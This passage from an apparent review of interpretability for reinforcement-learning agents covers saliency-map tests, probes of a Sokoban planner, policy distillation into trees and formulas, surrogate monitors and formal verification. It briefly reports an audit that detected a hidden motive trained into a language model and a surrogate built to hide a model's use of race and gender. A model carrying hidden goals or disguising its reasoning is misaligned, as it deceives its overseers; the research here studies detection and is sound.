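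The second claim came from Amidar, in which the player walks along passages and avoids enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as in normal play. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one could easily have arisen by chance.

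The third claim, made by people watching the maps, was that enemies light up as they approach because the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had no consistent relation to distance. It rose slightly as one of the five enemies came closer and fell slightly as another did. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, they found no measurable effect.

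None of the three claims survived testing. This does not show that all 46 published claims are false, because Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by looking for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, and tested only one kind of agent in two games. In Amidar, changing the score did harm the agent, so the map correctly marked the score as important but could not show how it mattered. In Breakout, the tunnel may have mattered in the original frame, and the mistake was to generalise to tunnels anywhere. The Breakout experiment also measured brightness rather than where the agent sent the ball. The results are therefore stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

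### Comparing saliency methods

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five saliency-map methods that alter parts of the screen. They used agents trained on four Atari games and 1,000 states from each game.

Huber and colleagues first randomised the agents' weights, starting with the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a value for each action. The maps from Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for game-playing agents, depended less on the output layer than those from a very similar method, which is a serious fault in an explanation of why the agent chose one action over another. The researchers built two modified versions to find the cause, and they propose a repair. The maps from LIME, a popular general-purpose method, kept much the same outlines after randomisation. This may be less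 damaging than it looks, because LIME divides the picture into segments before it scores them, so the outlines come partly from the picture and would remain however the network changed.

The second test starts with a screen of solid black or random noise and uncovers the picture 84 pixels (about 1.2 per cent) at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues avoided the opposite procedure, covering the highest-ranked pixels first, because it is too similar to how these maps are made to be an independent check.

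The researchers also had to decide which output should recover. These agents compute Q(*s*, *a*), which combines the value of the situation with the value of the action. A screen full of uneaten dots in Pac-Man might raise Q for every move without favouring any of them. So they ran one version of the test with Q and another with the advantage, Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), which is what the action adds to the value of the state. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two, so a map can accurately reflect the agent's estimate of how well the game is going but be a poor guide to why it chose a particular move.

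The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the five methods and kept those that did well on the uncovering test itself, provided that a map took no more than three seconds. An engineer who uses the default settings may therefore get worse maps.

The tests are also open to question. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that results depend on the size of the altered patches, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures. It also cites work on image classifiers in which researchers removed the pixels that a map ranked highest, retrained the classifier and found that several methods ranked pixels little better than a random ordering. Later work showed that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort such tests.

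Recent research has tried to make saliency maps more systematic or to test them on a case with a known answer. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency shifts between objects during training, so agents or training stages can be compared without interpreting any single frame. It mentions a 2021 study in which agents' maps came to resemble human gaze as their play improved. Such resemblance is poor evidence that a map is true of the policy, because an agent could score well for reasons no human player would think of.

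*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) offers an emulator of the Atari console through which gradients can flow, so researchers can test attribution methods on a complicated system whose workings they know completely. According to its review of the field, the 2018 paper that made blurring maps popular for Atari agents verified them in only one experiment, in which the researchers had planted the relevant feature themselves. The emulator is a better test bed than a planted feature, but a method that works on a console could still fail on a trained policy.

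### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Saliency maps relate a network's inputs to its outputs, while other post-hoc research examines its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The best evidence that post-hoc explanations can go beyond a high-level account comes from work on activations in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it repeats its computation three times before each move. Nobody programmed it to plan, but it plays better when it gets extra time before its first move.

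Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes. A probe is a very simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Theirs took the 32 numbers that one layer held for a square, g, and predicted what would happen there later: the next box to leave the square would go up, down, left or right, or no box would ever leave it. For each of these five answers *k*, the probe learned a list of weights w and computed a score

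lₖ = wₖ · g

and the highest score won. With only 160 weights, such a probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than a similar probe that saw only the board, so the network must have worked out much of the answer already. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own movements. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing, and they became more accurate when the agent had time to think.

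But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Bush and colleagues therefore wrote plans into the network. They designed levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. On squares along the short route they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the required direction:

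g′ = g + wₖ

They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Editing the last layer succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time in 200 levels where the agent had to walk a longer way, and 80.6 per cent of the time in 200 where it had to push a box a longer way. Random weights of similar size succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The 27.8 per cent is an average over five sets of random weights whose results varied widely, so some sets must have diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can deter it. Edits to the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for random weights.

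In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter version on difficult levels from the standard collection. Their best probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also measured how often editing the activations changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score in the first column combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, where 100 is best. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if it worked for any alternative direction without obviously ruining the level.

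| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box may give a detailed but false explanation. It predicts fairly well, and an engineer could easily present its output as the agent's intention, but editing the activations it reads changes the action only about one time in eighteen. This low rate does not prove that the network ignores the information, because the edits changed only one square at a time and left contradictory activations elsewhere, which the researchers suspect made the network malfunction.

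A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all the channels by hand and found that in many, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in one particular direction. They classed 59 as path channels, which together hold the plan. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Overwriting the channels for the agent's movement changed its action as intended 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. The probe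 did worse partly because it read channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. It gradually extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The 2024 study had found no mechanism for choosing between plans, but reported low confidence in this result.

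An explanation at this level makes predictions that a heat map would not. The agent doesn't keep track of how long each route is, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Short routes usually win because they join up first, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, after which a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

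The account is still incomplete. In the abstract, the researchers say they "partially reverse-engineer" the network. They could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels (22 per cent), and another 29 mix two or more directions. These channel counts do not measure how much of the network's behaviour is explained. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, though a simpler automatic check found the same main mechanisms in four others.

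Sokoban was also a favourable case. The network has only 1.29 million weights, and its channels line up with the squares of the board, so a researcher can easily see which square a high value refers to. The three-service controller has no such layout. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a network of another design, but they leave open whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments.

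### Larger networks and explanations in words

Researchers have tried to produce similar accounts of large language models, which are far bigger networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a team whose main aim was to understand such networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and the translations already contribute to Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier,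 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a passage of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. A good reconstruction is promising evidence of faithfulness, because text that left out everything important should not allow one. But the explanation remains hard to trust, because the training does not explicitly reward true or even readable text, and a passage could in principle carry the necessary information in a way that misleads a human reader.

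Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of this research, describes a test in which an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had translations of the model's activations, even without access to the training data, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. The translations sometimes contain invented details, including phrases that never appeared in the model's input. Researchers can catch those phrases by checking the input, but they cannot check invented details about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the translations, put little weight on single statements and seek confirmation by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments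 for every activation.

### Where the coarseness comes from

If Guo and colleagues mean that a post-hoc explanation has to be high-level, the Sokoban work refutes their premise. Without changing the trained agent, the researchers explained square by square which way each box would go and how the network had settled on that route. A weaker version of the premise is true of some methods. A saliency map only marks locations with different degrees of brightness, so it cannot express "this agent responds to tunnels on the right", however much computation is used to produce it. To establish that, an engineer has to use another method or run an experiment.

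Even a good explanation is limited by how much a reader has time to follow. On a 10 × 10 board, 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers, and the network updates them three times for every move. Nobody can follow that during a game, so the researchers draw arrows as a coarse summary. A doubtful reader can trace the arrows back to the channels and test them by editing the channels.

Translated activations are detailed, but people read them coarsely because they cannot yet trust single sentences. Better tools could remove that limit, though they would do little for an operator with ten seconds to spare. A controller for three mobile services is much closer in size to the Sokoban agent than to a language model, so a detailed and tested account of the controller seems possible in principle. Someone would first have to work out what its nine compressed inputs stand for, and then do the specialist work that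 the Sokoban analysis took.

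## How symbolic surrogates are built and checked

An engineer builds a symbolic surrogate by recording what the network does in many states and fitting the surrogate to those records, without having to work out what happens inside the network. Researchers call this process distillation, the network the teacher and the surrogate the student. The student is usually a decision tree.

### From recorded decisions to a tree

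The simplest method is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. The engineer runs the teacher, records each state with the action the teacher chose, and gives the records to a standard tree-fitting algorithm. The algorithm looks for the question that best separates the actions, such as "is the low-delay queue longer than 60 kilobytes?" It divides the records by the answer and repeats the search in each group until nearly all the records in a group share the same action or the tree reaches a size limit. The tree's output for each final group, or leaf, is the most common action in it.

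Problems start when the tree controls the system itself, because the records contain only states that the teacher reached. Suppose the tree once gives the low-delay service too few blocks. A queue builds up that the teacher would never have allowed. Nothing in the records resembles this state, so the tree's next choice is close to a guess, and a bad choice makes the queue even longer.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much such compounding errors can cost. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the student errs with probability ε per step in the states that the teacher visits. The student's extra cost can then be as high as

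T²ε

The square appears because a longer episode has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that the mistake can ruin. If ε is 0.001 and the first mistake ruins every later step, the student loses about 5 steps on average in an episode of 100, but about 19 in an episode of 200. Mistakes do less damage in many tasks, but Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the loss does grow with the square of the episode length.

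Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier records and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and keep the tree that does best in a validation test.

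The records now include the long queue, together with the teacher's way of clearing it. If ε is the student's error rate in the states that the student itself visits, the extra cost is at most

uTε

Here u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the loss grows only in proportion to the episode's length. With u = 5 and the same ε, the student loses at most 0.5 steps in a 100-step episode and 1 step in a 200-step episode. Keeping ε that low is harder than before, since the tree has more kinds of state to cover. But if the teacher cannot recover from a single mistake, as when a walking robot falls over, u grows with T and the loss again grows with the square of T.

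In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 students, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger produced better students than plain imitation on both classic control exercises and simulated robots. The students almost always matched their teachers on the classic exercises but fell short on average on robots and Atari games, even with the best method.

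### Weighting states by what a mistake would cost

In its basic form, DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how misleading this can be, using a corridor with a large prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only in the state with the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the teacher.

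Their method, VIPER, follows the same loop as DAgger but gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each recorded state by the return the teacher expects from it minus the return after the worst available action. A state with two actions worth 10 and 9.9 gets a weight of 0.1, while a state with actions worth 10 and −50 gets a weight of 60. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a fresh sample of the records in proportion to these weights, so the second state's record is 600 times as likely to be drawn as the first's. A small tree has only a few splits, and the weighting directs them to the states where the choice of action matters. For a teacher that always takes its best action, the weight equals the gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

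With more than two actions, the weight can overstate how much a mistake matters. If a state's actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50, its weight is 60, even though choosing the second action instead of the first loses only 0.1 in value. The tree may therefore use some of its branches to make a distinction that hardly matters.

Still, VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAgger's. In Pong, where the teacher received the screen and the tree received the position and motion of the ball and paddle, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. VIPER also lacks a guarantee when the student is a tree, because the theory behind DAgger requires a fitting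 method with mathematical properties that tree-fitting algorithms do not have. An engineer therefore has to test the result.

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. The farm sells its expected output in advance. If it produces more or less than expected, it pays or receives a price that depends on whether the deviation hurt or helped the grid. This price becomes known only after each 15-minute period. A neural network learned when to deviate. The student is an additive model, a sum of curves (one per input) and heat maps (one per pair of inputs), so an operator can see how much each curve or heat map contributed to a decision.

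The fitting procedure multiplies each squared error by a weight that rises with the extra profit the network made over a simple price rule. VIPER instead compares the teacher's action with the worst alternative. Bruninx and colleagues tested the controllers in a simulator with six months of real data.

| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
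| Price rule | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree of depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, all terms | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, terms chosen with experts | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, with value weighting | 0.58 | 82% |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93% |

The weighting reduced the remaining cost by about 8 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.58, but it did not make the model copy the network more closely. Both versions accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the network's actions. The errors presumably moved to periods when they added less to the cost.

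The choice of terms had a much larger effect. The researchers and experts cut the model from 15 terms to 7 and dropped or replaced effects that nobody could justify to the grid operator. One such effect would have made the farm keep moving in the direction its forecast error had already pushed it. The cuts raised the cost from 0.36 to 0.63. Bruninx and colleagues fitted the model to the teacher's own records without relabelling, which is less risky here than elsewhere because an episode lasts only 15 steps.

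### Programs, formulas and rules

A program can express things that are awkward in a tree, such as sums over recent readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) distilled a network that drives a simulated racing car into a program. A person first writes a sketch, a template that limits what the program may contain. Their sketch allowed if-then conditions and a standard kind of engineering controller, but left the conditions and numbers open. A search then fills in the template, looking for the program whose outputs are closest to the network's and labelling new states with the network's outputs, as DAgger does.

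The resulting program for the accelerator uses 2 of the car's 29 sensors. Its main rule sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise (distance and engine speed are both on scales that run up to 1). The rest of the program is a short sum that turns the gap between actual and target engine speed into an accelerator setting.

The program was slower than the network, with lap times of 62 seconds against 54 on one track and 159 against 110 on a harder one. But on four tracks that neither had driven before, the network crashed every time and the program always finished. The sketch probably explains much of the program's success, because it contains human knowledge about how to control a car. When either the sketch or relabelling was removed, a 12-hour search found no program that could complete the race.

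Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, avoid searching for a program. They train a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, and translate it directly into a decision tree that branches on weighted sums of the inputs. Their programs performed at least as well as those found by searches like Verma's, and often much better.

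The student can also be a formula. Kohler and colleagues print one for mountain car, where *x* is the car's position and *v* its velocity. The car takes the action with the highest score:

- **Push left:** 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- **Do not push:** −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- **Push right:** −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at *x* = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. By calculating these scores, a reader can see that the strategy is to push in the direction the car is already moving.

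Kohler and colleagues fixed the shape of this formula in advance and fitted only the numbers. Symbolic regression searches for the shape as well, by trying combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) applies it to a network that decides how many shares to hold as protection against an option. The formula is

holding = Black–Scholes value + g, limited to between 0 and 1

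The Black–Scholes value is the standard textbook answer, and g is a short correction that the search builds from the share price, the time left and the expected volatility. A trader can see from g where the network departs from the textbook. The formulas often did as well against the textbook method as the network did, but they were not better than the network on every measure.

A search of this kind produces many candidate formulas, some short and rough, others long and accurate, so choosing one requires a rule. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils agents that speed up algebra software, discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the smallest. It then picks the remaining formula with the best score, which rewards a large drop in error for little added length. Suppose formulas with 3, 9 and 25 symbols have errors of 0.30, 0.13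 and 0.10. The rule excludes the shortest because its error exceeds 0.15, which is 1.5 times the smallest error. It selects the 9-symbol formula over the 25-symbol one because the 16 extra symbols reduce the error by only 0.03.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and *S-REINFORCE* (2023) notes that the search problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Actions with several parts make the search harder. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeRAN, a system for mobile networks that deals with this by distilling each part of the action separately.

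Logic rules such as "jump if an enemy is close and the path is clear" raise a different difficulty. Neural networks learn by many small adjustments, but a rule that is either true or false can't be adjusted gradually. Differentiable logic replaces true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. If "close" has the value 0.9 and "clear" has 0.8, multiplying them, a common choice, gives the whole condition a value of 0.72. Each candidate rule also has a weight, and training raises the weights of rules that lead to good actions. A person can then read the rules with the highest weights.

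The method in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also learns weighted rules, but it adds them one at a time and uses no teacher, so the rules are the policy itself. For blackjack, one rule subtracts 0.769 from the value of taking a card if the player holds 17 or more and has no ace that can count as 11. Another subtracts 0.538 from the value of standing if the dealer shows 9 or more and the player holds between 8 and 20. Someone who read only the second rule might conclude that a player with 18 should take another card, so predicting the decision requires adding up all the rules that apply to each action and comparing the totals. With ten rules per action, the method matched standard agents in blackjack and mountain car but did badly in a taxi game with more complicated situations.

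### Describing, replacing or monitoring the network

What counts as a good surrogate depends on whether it describes a network that remains in control, replaces the network, or runs beside it as a monitor.

A surrogate that only describes a network has to agree with it in the states the network visits. Its errors do not compound, because it never acts, so plain imitation may be good enough. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, fitted trees that predict the agent's action from the positions and speeds of the objects on the screen. The trees were right 87 to 94 per cent of the time in Atlantis, Gopher, Breakout and Star Gunner. When the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, which made play more varied, accuracy fell to between 74 and 86 per cent. The surrogate also has to be small enough to read and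 has to depend on the same inputs as the network, and high fidelity guarantees neither.

A surrogate that replaces the network has to earn a high return in the states it reaches by itself. Agreement with the network is only a means to that end, as the corridor example shows, and the racing program did better on new tracks partly because it drove differently from the network. The engineer therefore has to test a replacement as a new controller. Relabelling and weighting are most useful for this kind of surrogate.

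A monitor computes its own action alongside the network's and raises an alarm when the two differ. It has to be fast, and the engineer has to know how often it disagrees with the network when nothing is wrong. A monitor with 98 per cent fidelity, watching the three-service controller make 14,400 decisions an hour, would raise 288 false alarms an hour. The monitor would be more useful if it reported a rise in the rate of disagreement, or only disagreements in states with a high VIPER weight.

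Even then, a monitor that learned from the network detects only changes in the network's behaviour. If the network has always mishandled a certain kind of traffic, the monitor has learned to do the same and will not flag it. And if engineers retrain the network without refitting the monitor, its alarms are no longer meaningful. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, lists such "surrogate drift" among the typical pitfalls. Guo and colleagues assign surrogates the role of monitor in their integrated system, but the studies described here test surrogates as descriptions of the network or replacements for it, so there is little evidence about how well surrogates work as monitors.

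### Speed, auditing and proof

Surrogates are usually fast. The wind-farm network has two layers of 256 units and needs about 67,000 multiplications per decision, while a tree of depth 3 needs three comparisons. Even a tree with thousands of nodes is quick, because each decision follows only one path from top to bottom.

The same property helps an auditor check a single decision, but not necessarily read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues measured both, using running time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision and file size for the effort of reading everything. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a small network could have a smaller file than a tree with a similar number of parameters. To imitate a network controlling a running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, so a person could follow any one decision but would be unlikely to read the whole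 tree. The tree earned a return of 4,014, against the network's 4,189.

The most distinctive advantage of symbolic surrogates is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a policy has some property in every possible state. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this with a 31-node decision tree that scored perfectly in tests on a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. Each leaf of the tree covers a region of states with straight boundaries, and the ball moves in straight lines, so the researchers could write the whole game as a set of linear inequalities. They then used a solver to search for any starting state from which the paddle would miss.

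The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers traced the fault to one region of states and added a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses, and every check took less than about five seconds. Because the tree was readable, people could audit it line by line and find, understand and correct the fault without retraining.

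Distillation introduced this mistake, which the original network did not make, and it went unnoticed because the test score was perfect. The proof for the repaired tree therefore does not apply to the network, which could have other faults that nobody has found.

A proof also depends on what the engineer knows about the environment. For the three-service controller, a solver could check the rule "never give the low-delay service fewer than 3 blocks" by inspecting each leaf. To prove that the queue never exceeds 60 kilobytes, it would also need a model of the traffic. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the real Atari Pong, so they proved only how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. A tool for verifying neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an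 hour.

### Does a proof about the tree cover the network?

The gap between tree and network matters most when the network stays in control. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) examined this gap with simulated drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Five drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Each drone's tree learned from 100,000 pairs of states and actions. At depth 15, a tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and agreed with the network in 97.9 per cent of new cases. Agreement was 78.2 per cent when the tree used only the drone's raw observations, without the 50 features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

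They translated the trees into a probabilistic model and gave it to a model checker, software that computes the probability of an event over all possible runs rather than a sample. Of 18 properties, 16 held, including all five safety limits. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. The two failures concerned performance. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8 per cent of runs, short of the required 50 per cent, and did not divide the work clearly enough.

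To carry such a result over to the network, Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound. If a tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of states, and an episode has H steps, then

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + Hε

Here Hε is 200 × 0.021, or 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, as the paper acknowledges. To guarantee a collision risk below 1 per cent, the trees would have to agree with the network in more than 99.996 per cent of states.

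The proof applies to the trees but not to the networks, so the researchers ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees under the tested conditions. One reason is that only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. But this evidence comes from sampling, and the researchers could have collected it without any trees.

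It also does not fully apply to the trees. Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and replaced the others with statistical estimates of their behaviour to keep the calculation manageable. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. They say this leaves the risk well below the 1 per cent limit, but the possible error alone exceeds that limit. For five drones, which form ten pairs, a risk of 0.3 per cent plus a possible error of 0.8 points gives a worst case of 1.1 per cent, also slightly over the limit. The true error is probably much smaller. They expect a more cautious method to give a bound of about 0.8 per cent for five drones, but they have not yet applied it.

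An operator who wants the proof to apply to the drones in flight could use the trees to control them instead of the networks. This would reduce performance somewhat, since the networks captured all three targets in 48.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 43.8 per cent in the model of the trees.

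## How surrogates oversimplify a policy

Guo and colleagues warn that surrogates may oversimplify a policy and so mislead people. A surrogate can do this in four ways. It can choose different actions from the network. It can make few mistakes overall but make them in the rare states where they do the most damage. It can choose the same action for a different reason. Or its vocabulary (the inputs it can test and the outputs it can produce) can be too limited to express distinctions the network makes. Fidelity, the figure researchers usually report, measures only how often the surrogate's actions differ from the network's.

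### What fidelity leaves out

Fidelity is easy to overrate because a policy acts many times in a row. If a surrogate agrees with the network at 95 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that they agree throughout a 100-step run is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Real errors often come in bursts because successive states are similar, so surrogates with the same fidelity can have very different chances of predicting a whole run. If the errors in this example came five at a time, a run would contain one burst on average, and about 37 per cent of runs would contain none.

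An average over states also hides where the errors occur. If 144 of the three-service controller's 14,400 decisions an hour come during sudden surges of low-delay traffic, and the surrogate gets all of those wrong but the rest right, its fidelity is still 99 per cent. In the drone simulation, by contrast, only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred near a collision. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, encountered the problem when they tried to shrink trees by cutting the branches that the policy used least, because some of those branches were crucial to the return. Their method now reruns the policy after each cut and rejects the cut if the return drops too far.

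A surrogate can match a model's every output and still give different reasons for its decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two inputs that are always equal. The model tests one and the surrogate tests the other, so they agree in every case. The researchers then wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, and found a surrogate that mentioned neither but had 98.2 per cent fidelity. Only 9 per cent of the law students who saw the real rules would have trusted the model enough to deploy it, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw the surrogate. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap is very large. Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people on purpose, but an ordinary fitting algorithm can pick the wrong one of two correlated inputs by accident.

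Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the same thing in reinforcement learning. They trained 100 networks to copy one optimal policy for a simulated taxi, each from a different random start. A model checker established that 82 of them behaved identically in every state they could reach while completing five jobs, yet many of the 82 ranked the inputs differently, as measured by saliency. The researchers then gave five of these networks more jobs. With seven jobs, one network always finished, one finished 94 per cent of the time, one 18 per cent, and two never did, so perfect agreement on five jobs did not carry over to seven. The different rankings may not be the cause, because with extra jobs the input that counts completed jobs takes values that did not occur in training, and the networks' behaviour there may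 be little more than chance.

A student project shows what a poor vocabulary can do. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network can apply any force between −3 and 3. A tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves, so it has at most 128 forces to choose from. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network did. But the network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept switching rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, which would wear out a real motor. The return could not register the difference because the reward is one point for every step the pole stays up. (Al-Tamari and Kadour put the pole's swing at about 0.5 radians and the failure limit at 0.209, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

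A surrogate can also oversimplify a policy because of its inputs. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a threshold. If the right action depends on the pole's angle plus some multiple of its speed, the tree can only approximate the boundary with a staircase of small splits. Al-Tamari and Kadour avoided this by adding the sum as an extra input, so a single split could represent the boundary. Symbols can also be too coarse. Duttagupta and colleagues record only which quarter of its range a number falls in, so two quite different queues in the same quarter get the same symbol. Such losses lower fidelity only when they change the action, and even then the score doesn't show whether the engineer should add more leaves or better inputs.

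### A better controller and a doubtful explanation

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) presents a tree that often chooses different actions from its teacher and outperforms it. The simulated power grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. A line that carries too much power for too long disconnects, which pushes the power onto other lines and can start a blackout. The controller has 219 actions that change how equipment connects inside a substation, which can reduce the load on a line.

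Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a neural network on this task and recorded it only in stressed states, where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. For each such state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 larger trees that vote. All the controllers then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each.

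| Controller | Agreement with the network's top action (%) | Average reward | Episodes completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Neural network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3 | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3 | 5,581 | 59 |

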